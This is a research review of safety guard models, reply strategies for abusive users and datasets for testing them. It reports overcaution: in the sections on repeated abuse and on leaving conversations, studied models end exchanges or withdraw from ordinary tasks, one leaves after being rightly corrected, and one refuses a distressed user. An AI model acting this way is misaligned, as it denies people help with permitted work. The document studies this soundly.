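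A false-alarm rate of 2% is low compared with the rates in recent tests. The version of LR-Guard in the table above wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which tests whether guards flag innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" On Aegis 2.0 it wrongly flagged 40% of the safe prompts, whereas the version trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged 16%. Much of the 40% therefore probably comes from different definitions of "safe" rather than from innocent words being mistaken for harmful ones.

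*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on about 2,000 prompts and 5,000 responses. The guard with the best F1 on prompts wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones and missed 10% of unsafe ones. The guard with the best F1 on responses wrongly flagged 15% and missed 11%. In one example, a guard from OpenAI flagged a harmless question about investment products because it misclassified general information as unqualified financial advice, and it also flagged the answer.

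Some of these "false alarms" may be correct. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rechecked a sample of the prompts in WildGuard's data and disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels. For 15.2% of the sample, they judged a prompt harmful that had been labelled safe, and for 12.3% the reverse. With labels this uncertain, a difference of a few percentage points between two guards' error rates is weak evidence that one is better.

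Other mistakes are clear. Schneider and colleagues disagreed with OpenAI's tool on 8% of the conversations they read. They considered 4.6% plainly misclassified and 3.4% toxic only in certain contexts. The tool flagged a programmer who asked "how can I remove these children?" about elements of a web page. It also gave a score of 0 to a request for a sexual story about a 13-year-old.

#### Languages and dialects

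Guards also make more errors in some languages than in others. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, guards scored lower in seven South-East Asian languages than on the same material in English. But Wu and colleagues found that 17 of the 18 guards they tested had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts and responses than on English ones. WildGuard, for example, scored 75% on responses to Chinese prompts and 68% on responses to English ones. The researchers sampled the Chinese and English prompts separately, however, so the Chinese ones may have been easier to judge.

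These scores combine false alarms with misses, which affect users in different ways. If a guard raises more false alarms in Burmese, Burmese speakers get fewer of their questions answered, whereas more misses mean they see more harmful responses. A developer needs to measure both error rates in each language to know which problem to fix.

The same unfairness can occur within a language. A filter that flags every slur will block people who use a reclaimed slur affectionately about themselves. Chance and colleagues found that even members of the same community disagree about when such a word is offensive. Tests that report results only by language can't show how often this happens.

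### What each mistake costs

A false alarm on a user's message can deny help to someone who has done nothing wrong. In 2024, Schneider and colleagues found that OpenAI's latest model refused a message from someone who felt lonely, wanted to hurt themselves and asked to be cheered up. The effect on a user would be the same whether a filter or the model itself caused the refusal.

Missing a harmful user message may do no damage, because the model may refuse the request or a check on the response may catch any harmful text. If that check misses a harmful response, the user sees it. A false alarm on either a user message or a response blocks an answer, but after one on a response, the system can generate another without asking the user to rephrase.

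A rough calculation shows the combined effect of these differences. Suppose users send 10,000 messages, 90 of them harmful, and each check catches 90% of harmful text and wrongly flags 2% of harmless text. Suppose also that the model, like those tested by Mishra and colleagues, gives harmful responses to 7% of harmful prompts and 0.25% of harmless ones.

| What the system checks | Harmful responses that reach users | Harmless messages and safe responses blocked |
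|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 0 |
| User messages | 25 | 198 |
| Responses | 3.1 | 199 |
| Both | 2.5 | 392 |

Checking responses prevents far more harm than checking user messages, with about the same number of false alarms. Checking both prevents only 0.6 more harmful responses than checking responses alone, and nearly doubles the false alarms.

This result depends heavily on the 0.25% rate at which harmless prompts lead to harmful responses. Harmless prompts are so common that they lead to 25 of the 31 harmful responses, and a check on user messages can prevent those only by wrongly flagging the prompt. But the rate comes from only about 50 responses that a language model labelled harmful, and some of those labels may be wrong. If harmless prompts never led to harmful responses, either check alone would let 0.6 harmful responses through. However, Hu and colleagues found harmful responses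 to 8% of safe prompts, though most were mild.

The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both may miss the same unfamiliar slur. It counts only harmful responses, so it leaves out other reasons to check user messages, such as saving computation or noticing that a user is in danger.

Developers can allow for the different costs by setting a separate threshold for each side. If *p* is the probability that a text is harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when:

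*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a harmful response that reaches a user is as bad as ten false alarms. The system should then block any response that is more than 1/11 (about 9%) likely to be harmful. Missing a harmful user message is much less serious, because only 7% of such messages lead to a harmful response and the check on responses misses only 10% of those. On average, missing one is as bad as 10 × 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.07 false alarms, so the system should block a user message only if it is at least 93% likely to be harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* uses similar reasoning when it counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful.

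For more dangerous content, both thresholds should be much lower. If a response that could help someone build a weapon is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the thresholds would be 0.1% for responses and 12.5% for user messages. A guard's score may not be an accurate probability, so developers would have to compare its scores with labelled examples from their own traffic before using such thresholds.

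## What a system does after detecting abuse

If a system detects that its response is unsafe before the user sees it, it can discard the response and generate another. It can't do this with an offensive user message, because the user has already sent it and is waiting for an answer. If the system doesn't reply, the user will interpret the silence as a response.

Directed hostility is harder to answer than a request for a racist joke because the user may not have asked for anything the system could refuse. Most research on how to reply deals with abuse aimed at the system itself, much of it sexual.

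### Six kinds of reply

The table gives invented replies to "Talk dirty to me", a typical sexual demand.

| Strategy | What the system does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Canned reply | Sends a stock sentence | "Sorry, I can't respond to that." |
| Change of subject | Introduces a new topic | "What music do you like?" |
| Polite refusal | Declines without criticising the user | "I'd prefer not to discuss that." |
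| Rebuke | Tells the user that the message was inappropriate | "That isn't an acceptable thing to say." |
| Empathy | Declines but shows understanding of what the user wanted | "I know that's not the answer you hoped for. I'm sorry." |
| Ending the conversation | Stops taking part | "I'm ending our conversation here." |

These strategies overlap. Developers can write any of the replies in advance, and a system can combine several of them. For instance, the two-stage filter that Xu and colleagues tested used prewritten replies to change the subject.

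### How people rated the replies

Cercas Curry and Rieser's *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* tested how dialogue systems available in 2018 replied to 109 abusive messages, which summarised what real customers had said to a chatbot. The systems included Alexa, Siri, ELIZA and five adult chatbots, the last included as examples of bad behaviour. The researchers sorted the 2,441 replies by type, then asked 472 crowd workers to rate how appropriate they were, meaning how acceptable they would be in a workplace. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

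Polite refusals scored highest (0.48), followed by no answer at all (0.45). Rebukes scored 0.42 and changes of subject 0.41, while flirting and insulting the user back both scored 0.34. Ratings varied so much that the standard deviation within each type of reply was larger than the gap between the best and worst types. Flirting was bound to score badly, because the researchers had excluded workers who usually gave high ratings to the adult chatbots, and those chatbots often flirted.

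Ratings varied with the rater's age. People aged 45 and over gave jokes 0.31, their lowest score for any type of reply, whereas the younger groups gave them 0.43 to 0.45. Those aged 18 to 24 were less tolerant than older raters of evasive answers and of systems that claimed not to know what to say. These comparisons use only 190 raters, so the age groups were small. Men and women gave similar ratings.

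Ratings also depended on the abuse that came before the reply.

| Reply | After questions about gender or sexuality | After sexual comments | After sexualised insults | After sexual demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Rebuke | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Change of subject | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Evasive answer | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Joke | 0.44 | 0.40 | none given | 0.43 |

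People were more willing to accept a rebuke after a sexualised insult than after a question such as "Are you gay?" Cercas Curry and Rieser conclude that the reply should depend on the severity of the abuse, although their four categories differ in kind as well as severity. Polite refusal ranked first or second in every category, but the commercial assistants rarely used it. Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, refused politely 17% of the time and Alexa 2%.

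The raters were reading conversations they had not taken part in. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledge that the better test is whether a reply stops real users from being abusive.

### A live trial on Alexa

In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) tested ways of responding to offensive users. From May to August 2020, they ran a chatbot that owners of Alexa devices could reach by saying "let's chat". When the chatbot detected an offensive message, it selected one response strategy and used it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then counted the conversations in which the user was offensive again.

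They used two detectors. The one that triggered the replies looked for 500 common offensive messages, so that the chatbot would seldom accuse an innocent user. Its precision was 92% and its recall was 64%. The one that counted repeat offences looked for any offensive phrase. It caught every offensive message in a sample of 500, but its precision was only 83%.

| Reply | Conversations | User offended again |
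|---|---|---|
| Asking "Why did you say that?" | 1,755 | 95.2% |
| The same, with the user's name | 836 | 94.7% |
| Polite refusal, with the user's name | 867 | 93.8% |
| Polite refusal | 1,724 | 91.8% |
| Rebuke and change of subject | 1,859 | 47.1% |
| Polite refusal and change of subject | 1,759 | 46.6% |
| Empathy and change of subject | 1,814 | 43.2% |
| Polite refusal, with the user's name, and change of subject | 860 | 40.6% |

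The paper's main result is that the rate of repeat offences was 43% when the chatbot responded with empathy and a change of subject, compared with 92% when it only refused politely. The rate was slightly lower, at 41%, when the chatbot refused, used the user's name and changed the subject, but it could do this only if the user had given a name.

Almost all of the improvement came from changing the subject. After a bare refusal, users who offended again generally did so in their next message, and the few who did not offend again usually left just as quickly. After a change of sub, users who offended again took about 7 to 9 turns to do so, and the others kept talking for 12 to 16 turns. Longer conversations give users more chances to be offensive and the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, so the true benefit of changing the subject may be larger than the measured one.

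The evidence for empathy is much weaker. Empathy beat polite refusal by only three or four percentage points when both came with a change of subject, and Li and colleagues say they would need more data to be confident of that difference. They didn't test empathy or a rebuke without a change of subject. They also measured behaviour only within single conversations, so their figures don't show whether users were politer in later ones.

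#### Reducing abuse without condoning it

A reply that reduces repeat abuse can still be a bad one. More than half of the offensive messages in the trial were sexual, and Alexa has a female voice by default. Li and colleagues warn that if the system doesn't point out that a message was inappropriate, users may come to believe such behaviour goes unnoticed in real life too. Dinan and colleagues also object to judging replies by how often users reoffend, since a reply that does well on that measure may still seem to condone what the user said.

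This objection applies especially to the empathetic script, in which the chatbot told users that it would talk about the subject if it could, and apologised for disappointing them. In reply to a sexual demand, that sounds as if the chatbot is willing but not allowed to take part.

Crowd workers' opinions can't replace measuring repeat abuse. They rated polite refusal highest, but when it was used alone in live conversations, users responded with more abuse 92% of the time.

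The trial suggests that developers can largely avoid this conflict, because a system can object to abuse and then change the subject without drawing much more abuse than a gentler reply would. After a rebuke and a change of subject, users offended again in 47.1% of conversations. The rate was practically the same for a polite refusal followed by a change of subject, and about four percentage points lower for the empathetic version.

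Changing the subject to something like music works for a chatbot whose only purpose is conversation, but a user who swears at an assistant while asking it to fix a program still wants help with the program.

### Harmless tasks and rising abuse

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* examines this second situation with eight models, which Guey and colleagues tested in July 2026. Each model had 48 conversations in which a scripted user asked for ordinary help and moved over five turns from a neutral request through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. Half of the conversations were in English and half in Chinese. Each model also had eight conversations in which the user was frustrated throughout but never insulting, for a total of 448 conversations across the eight models.

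The researchers labelled several features of each response separately because "refusal" could mean different things. They counted a model as ending the exchange only if it said unconditionally that it wouldn't continue and offered no way to resume. "Stepping back" covers milder withdrawal, such as pausing until the user calms down. The table shows the responses to the fifth and most abusive message.

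| Model | Ends the exchange | Steps back | Says help is available | Works on a task | Objects to the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 50% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 52% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 100% | 15% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 100% | 17% | 65% |
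| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 83% | 79% | 75% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange in 24 of 48 conversations, and four other models never did. But a model can continue the exchange without helping. The two Claude models always said help was available but did some work in only 7 or 8 of their 48 responses. A user who needed the program fixed would have been little better off with them than with Gemini, except for knowing how to get help later.

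Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 usually objected to the abuse and carried on working. Judging by the percentages, Grok did both in at least two-thirds of its responses. Gemini never objected. It typically closed with a short line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", which doesn't tell users that their behaviour was the reason.

No model ended a conversation in the first three turns. Four conversations ended at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth. Endings were about equally common in English and Chinese. The models ended 1 of 64 conversations in which the messages expressed frustration without insults, compared with 11 of 96 abusive conversations about the same tasks. This suggests that the models were reacting to the abuse rather than to complaints in general, but the two sets of messages also differed in other ways.

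#### How far to trust the labels

Three language models labelled every response, and each response got the majority label. Against human labels, their F1 was 84% for ending the exchange but 64 to 68% for stepping back. The difference between 50% and 0% in the first column is therefore fairly reliable, but the figures in the second column are rough.

The judges saw only one user message and the reply to it, so if a model had finished the task in an earlier turn, a reply with no further work would look like withdrawal. The label for working on a task also doesn't measure whether the work was correct, or whether it was what the user had originally asked for.

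A conversation stays open after a model says it is over. The researchers sent the fifth message even when a model had said at the fourth that the conversation was over, and the model said so again in only one of those four conversations. Because the abuse followed a script, the experiment can't show whether any of these responses would have calmed a real user.

### Closing the conversation for good

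The software around the model has to stop accepting messages to end a conversation for good. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes two early examples. Microsoft's Bing Chat could close a conversation if a classifier flagged it or if it became confrontational. Users complained that it did so too often, probably because the feature was mainly meant to avoid controversial output. Auren, a personal growth app built on Claude, lets the model block a user for a period the model chooses, or permanently for serious abuse.

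Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced a similar feature in the company's consumer chat apps. The feature is mainly meant to protect the model rather than the user. Anthropic is "highly uncertain" whether its models have any moral status, but it wants to take precautions that require little effort in case their welfare matters. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what the company calls "apparent distress" when users sought harmful content. In simulations where it could end conversations, it tended to end harmful ones. This happened mostly when users persisted after repeated refusals.

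Anthropic tells the model to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks it to. The model must not end a conversation if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. According to Ensign and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, the model must also warn the user before ending the conversation.

The user can't send anything more in the closed conversation but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so the feature does little to restrain a determined abuser. It also seems hard to trigger, at least judging by one reporter's attempt, described in The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, in which the model kept chatting.

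#### The 2026 rule against abusing models

In October 2026 Anthropic added a rule for users, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) set 12 November as the date for the new policy to take effect. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that ending conversations is the main way of enforcing the rule, which exempts everyday frustration, criticism and legitimate testing. The conversation-ending feature now covers Claude Code, the company's programming tool, as well as its chat app, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

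Sood notes that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users for this, but its general terms let Anthropic warn, restrict or suspend anyone it suspects of breaking any of its rules.

A classifier that reads one message at a time would struggle to apply the new rule. Abuse is "sustained" only over several messages, and whether it is "needless" depends on why the user is doing it, since role-play and testing can also involve streams of insults. The model in the conversation has more of this context, which is an argument for letting it decide.

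#### Leaving too readily

A model that can leave conversations may leave some it should have continued. Ensign and colleagues gave three small and medium-sized open models a way to leave real conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, an older collection of published ChatGPT conversations. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of them, depending on the model and how the researchers offered the exit. These figures are probably too high, because some exits were false positives and models left more often when continuing a conversation another model had started. Allowing for both, the researchers estimate 0.06% to 7%.

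Models also left conversations for reasons other than abuse. One left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, and messages about mental health or in capital letters could have the same effect. Ending a conversation with a distressed user could harm them, so Anthropic's exception for people at risk is important, but it doesn't cover everyone who is upset.

Leaving also differs from refusing. Ensign and colleagues estimate that in up to 13% of the real conversations, a model would leave without having refused anything. In tests on two models, jailbreaks made refusals less common but tended to make exits more common. Letting a model leave might therefore stop some harmful conversations that it wouldn't refuse, though the researchers didn't test this as a safeguard.

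They suggest less final ways to exit a conversation. A system could impose a short timeout that grows longer with repeated abuse, or the model could stop replying until the user calms down or changes the subject.

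## Whether research on system responses is scarce

In 2021, Dinan and colleagues wrote that much of the research on detecting offensive language dealt with social media, and far less of it dealt with dialogue systems. They added that the work on dialogue systems generally checked user input rather than system responses, and mostly searched for keywords. If this is still true, developers know little about how well their classifiers catch offensive responses.

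### The papers behind the 2021 claim

The survey's references support the statement about social media well. They include studies of Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, three surveys of detection methods, two reviews of datasets, and several competitions in which many teams built detectors for the same data. For detection in dialogue systems, Dinan and colleagues cite nine papers. These are examples, not a systematic count, but other researchers describe the same imbalance. Bassani and Sanchez (2024) say in *GuardBench* that the moderation of social media and forums received significant attention over the previous decade, and cite ten papers with datasets from such sites.

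Three of the nine papers on dialogue systems deal with responses. In 2017, Ram and colleagues used keywords and machine learning to find system responses that were profane, sexual, hateful or violent. Xu and colleagues applied one classifier to both sides of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues studied "malevolent" responses, but their data came from people on Twitter, so only two of the nine papers checked anything a dialogue system had said.

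The statement about keywords is the weakest. Dinan and colleagues cite seven papers in their general discussion of detection for dialogue, and four of them used keywords. One of the four describes the chatbot Alana v2, whose developers also trained a detector. Six of all nine papers used a trained classifier.

The survey also cites at least five papers on making language models produce less offensive text, for example by training them on a small set of carefully chosen examples or by steering them away from toxic words as they generate text. Researchers had therefore studied what systems say, but they had put more effort into preventing offensive responses than into detecting them.

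Xu and colleagues' complaint about relying on human-written data is similar, but Emily Dinan co-wrote both papers, so this is hardly independent support. Deng and colleagues, a separate group, wrote in 2023 that most research on toxic language had focused on single sentences, which would also leave classifiers unprepared for responses that are unsafe only in context.

The claim started to go out of date in the year the survey appeared, when ToxiChat and DiaSafety, which both contain labelled responses, also came out.

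### Why researchers studied responses less

Bassani and Sanchez translated about 31,000 prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. They left out responses because their model translated short prompts well but long responses badly. Larger versions of the model had the same problem.

Another documented reason is how developers use guards. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench*, developers most commonly block harmful prompts and send a fixed refusal. A developer who does only this doesn't need a response classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that a harmful prompt may now cause a system to take an action, such as using a tool, where it once produced only text. That makes it more important to stop the prompt before the system starts work.

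These explanations date from 2024 to 2026, so they account for recent gaps better than for the earlier imbalance that Dinan and colleagues described. Explanations for that imbalance are mostly inference.

One likely reason is that social media posts were easy to collect. Even researchers who wanted examples of bad responses, such as Zhang and colleagues and the DiaSafety team, took many of them from Twitter or Reddit. The supply of data probably had some influence on what people studied, though Dinan and colleagues don't say it was the deciding factor.

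Researchers may also have thought it unnecessary to check the responses of scripted systems, since the developers knew in advance what those systems would say. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a move from chatbots with rigid response patterns to language models, which can generate undesirable responses. This confirms that the systems changed, but not that scripts had led researchers to neglect responses. Scripts can't be the whole explanation either, because some early chatbots also used text that their developers had not written. The first version of Alana, for example, read out the news article about Santa Claus. Ram and colleagues were also already checking responses in 2017.

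A third possible reason is that responses go out of date with each new model, whereas researchers can send the same prompts to any model. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on the safety of language models and found that 112 were made to evaluate models. Someone evaluating a new model needs prompts and gets the responses from the model itself, so publishing old responses with the prompts would add little. It would, however, help anyone who wants to train or test a response classifier.

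A dataset that contains only prompts may come from research on responses, if its creators sent the prompts to a model and judged its responses. Other researchers can't reuse those judgements unless the creators also published the responses and their labels.

### Counting prompts and responses

The number of safety datasets has grown quickly. Of the 144 that Röttger and colleagues found, only nine date from 2020 or earlier, and 59 came out in 2024. They classify 88 as chat-style prompts but don't report how many datasets include labelled responses.

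Bassani and Sanchez come closest to a systematic count. For their test of guard models, they considered over 100 datasets and kept 35, which they divided into prompts and conversations. In a conversation, the label applies to the last message. The totals below are sums of the dataset sizes they list.

| | Prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 28 | 7 |
| Examples | about 30,200 | about 57,400 |
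| Datasets with only unsafe examples | 19 | 0 |

Prompt datasets outnumber conversation datasets by four to one, but the conversation datasets contain almost twice as many examples. However, the last message in a conversation isn't always a system response, and in *ConvAbuse* it is the user's abuse. The largest conversation dataset, *ProsocialDialog*, has labels such as "needs intervention", which seem to describe a statement that the system should object to. Without those two datasets, about 31,500 conversation examples remain, roughly as many as there are prompts. By this count, labelled responses aren't rare, but they come from very few datasets, so a mistake or an odd labelling rule in one can affect many results.

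The 19 datasets with only unsafe prompts can't be used to test whether a guard raises false alarms. Bassani and Sanchez note that many of the datasets they used were not originally meant to test guards. Many of the harmful questions had no answers, so they had a model without safety training write about 22,000 responses, half safe and half unsafe. For the safe ones, they told the model that the user was malicious and asked it to reply helpfully and constructively, which kept it from just refusing.

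Their ratio of 28 to 7 doesn't describe the whole field, because they left out social media datasets, jailbreaks and anything labelled automatically, and their search ended in 2024.

#### Fewer responses in other languages

*SEA-SafeguardBench* compares some newer benchmarks. It lists seven that came before it, including four with more than one language: XSafety, MultiJail, PolyGuardPrompts and RabakBench.

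| Benchmark | Languages | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| WildGuard's test data | 1 | 1,725 | 1,725 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1 | 1,964 | 852 |
| XSafety | 10 | 28,000 | none |
| MultiJail | 10 | 3,150 | none |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | 29,325 | 29,325 |
| RabakBench | 4 | 528 | none |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | 8 | 13,830 | 7,810 |

All three English benchmarks include responses, though Aegis 2.0 has fewer than half as many responses as prompts. Three of the four earlier multilingual benchmarks have none. PolyGuardPrompts supplies 91% of all the responses in the seven earlier benchmarks, so testing a response classifier in several languages depends heavily on it. The shortage is worse because safety datasets in other languages are uncommon. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of their 144 datasets were only in English.

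#### Response labels in guard research

Tests of guard models have become more balanced between prompts and responses since 2023. When Inan and colleagues introduced Llama Guard that year, they tested it on prompts from their own data and two public collections, but on responses only from their own data. By May 2026, *GLiGuard* could compare guards on five collections of prompts and four of responses.

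Some recent work mainly judges the system's behaviour. *UniGuard* (2026) uses a language model to write training conversations of 5 to 12 turns. In some, the user keeps pressing after a refusal. The label must describe how the assistant behaved over the whole conversation, not just what the user asked for.

Prompts still tend to get broader coverage than responses. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, introduces separate tests for user queries and system responses, both large enough to compare guards. The query test has 63,431 examples covering 160 kinds of risk, and the response test has 29,972 examples covering 25.

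### Guards and tests that cover only prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0*, from July 2026, describes a guard that checks only prompts. This was unusual. Its developers compare it with seven earlier guards and classifier systems, including Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, and all seven check both prompts and responses. The developers said they planned to add response classification, and they released a response guard in November. LR-Guard also checks only prompts.

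*SEA-SafeguardBench* scores one of its 20 models and three of its four commercial services (Azure AI Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation tool and LakeraGuard) on prompts but not on responses. A developer therefore can't use this benchmark to find out how well these tools judge responses. The missing scores don't prove that the tools can't judge them, since *ShareChat* used OpenAI's tool on both users and systems.

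Some new evaluations also omit responses. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tests 14 guards on 79,331 English texts and lists the lack of responses among its limitations. About 85% of the texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of web snippets for language models to complete. These snippets aren't messages to a dialogue system, and their labels come from Perspective's scores. Bassani and Sanchez had excluded the collection for both reasons.

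Another 11,553 texts came from BeaverTails, which pairs prompts with responses. Bassani and Sanchez apply its labels to the response. If Harsh and colleagues gave the guards only the prompts, as their stated limitation implies, they compared the guards' classifications with labels for responses that the guards had not received.

Harsh and colleagues also suggest that Llama Guard 4 relies on keywords, because it missed only 19% of texts in categories they call explicit, such as violence, but 83% in categories they call implicit. If so, the keyword problem of 2021 persisted in a much larger model. But the guard missed 88% of profanity, which a keyword list finds most easily. A better explanation is probably that Llama Guard's policy doesn't forbid swearing.

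#### What a prompt-only guard leaves undone

*SEA-SafeguardBench* also tested how much a system gains by handling responses as well as prompts. In one arrangement, the system blocked every prompt the guard considered harmful. In the other, it warned the model about such prompts, let it answer, and rewrote any response the guard considered harmful. The paper tested each arrangement with Llama Guard 3 and with correct labels in place of a guard. The table shows the results for Gemma 3. "Answered" means that the model didn't refuse. Language models made both judgements.

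| Arrangement | Safe responses | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Block prompts, Llama Guard 3 | 96.8% | 61.8% |
| Warn and rewrite, Llama Guard 3 | 95.2% | 69.3% |
| Block prompts, correct labels | 97.4% | 54.6% |
| Warn and rewrite, correct labels | 99.7% | 68.8% |

Even with correct labels, blocking prompts left 2.6% of responses unsafe, because the model sometimes gave unsafe responses to prompts the system let through. Rewriting responses removed nearly all of these, as expected with a guard that makes no mistakes, and the model answered more often.

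With Llama Guard 3, however, blocking prompts was slightly safer than rewriting responses. The advantage of checking responses therefore depends on a classifier that judges them well. This may help keep prompt-only systems common, since unreliable classifiers give developers less reason to check responses, and researchers then have less reason to collect them.

### The opposite complaint

In 2026, by contrast, Zeng and colleagues argued that safety research focuses on harm produced by models and pays less attention to what users say to them. They say most studies of abusive users relied on small collections and came before today's assistants. Researchers who study jailbreaks treat them as a security problem and don't consider whether the user is hostile. Even large collections of real conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, have mostly been used to build moderation models. Like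 Dinan and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a count of studies.

Both complaints can be right, because they concern different years and different kinds of offence. Dinan and colleagues were describing research from a time when users often insulted chatbots and researchers seldom checked the responses. Research on user messages has since turned mainly to solicitation, such as "Write a joke about how stupid people in the next town are", whereas Zeng and colleagues are concerned with directed hostility, such as "You are useless". Thousands of new prompts for testing guards do little to show how often or why people abuse a system. Bassani and Sanchez used 35 existing datasets, of which only *ConvAbuse*, from 2021, is devoted to real users' abuse of dialogue systems.

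A claim that research neglects "the user's side" or "the system's side" is too broad to test, because researchers can study a user's message closely as a request for harmful text and still ignore whether it is abusive.

### How much of the 2021 claim is still true

| Claim by Dinan and colleagues | In 2021 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Much detection research studies social media | Well supported | Unclear, because the later reviews don't count social media studies |
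| Far less studies dialogue systems | Well supported | Out of date as a description of a small field |
| It generally checks user input | Supported by a short list of papers | Out of date for most guard models, still partly true of test data |
| It mostly relies on keywords | True of four papers out of seven | Out of date |

The shortage of test data matters most for responses that are offensive rather than dangerous. Bassani and Sanchez classify only two of their seven conversation datasets as focused on hate, both from 2021. *ConvAbuse* labels users' messages, and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, collected by Xu and colleagues, uses responses from chatbots built in 2020 or earlier.

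The other five conversation datasets cover safety in general, which can include hate speech but also weapons, crime and self-harm. A guard can score well on these datasets by recognising dangerous instructions but could still miss a plain insult like "They are all stupid". HaloGuard's response guard isn't meant to catch such insults.
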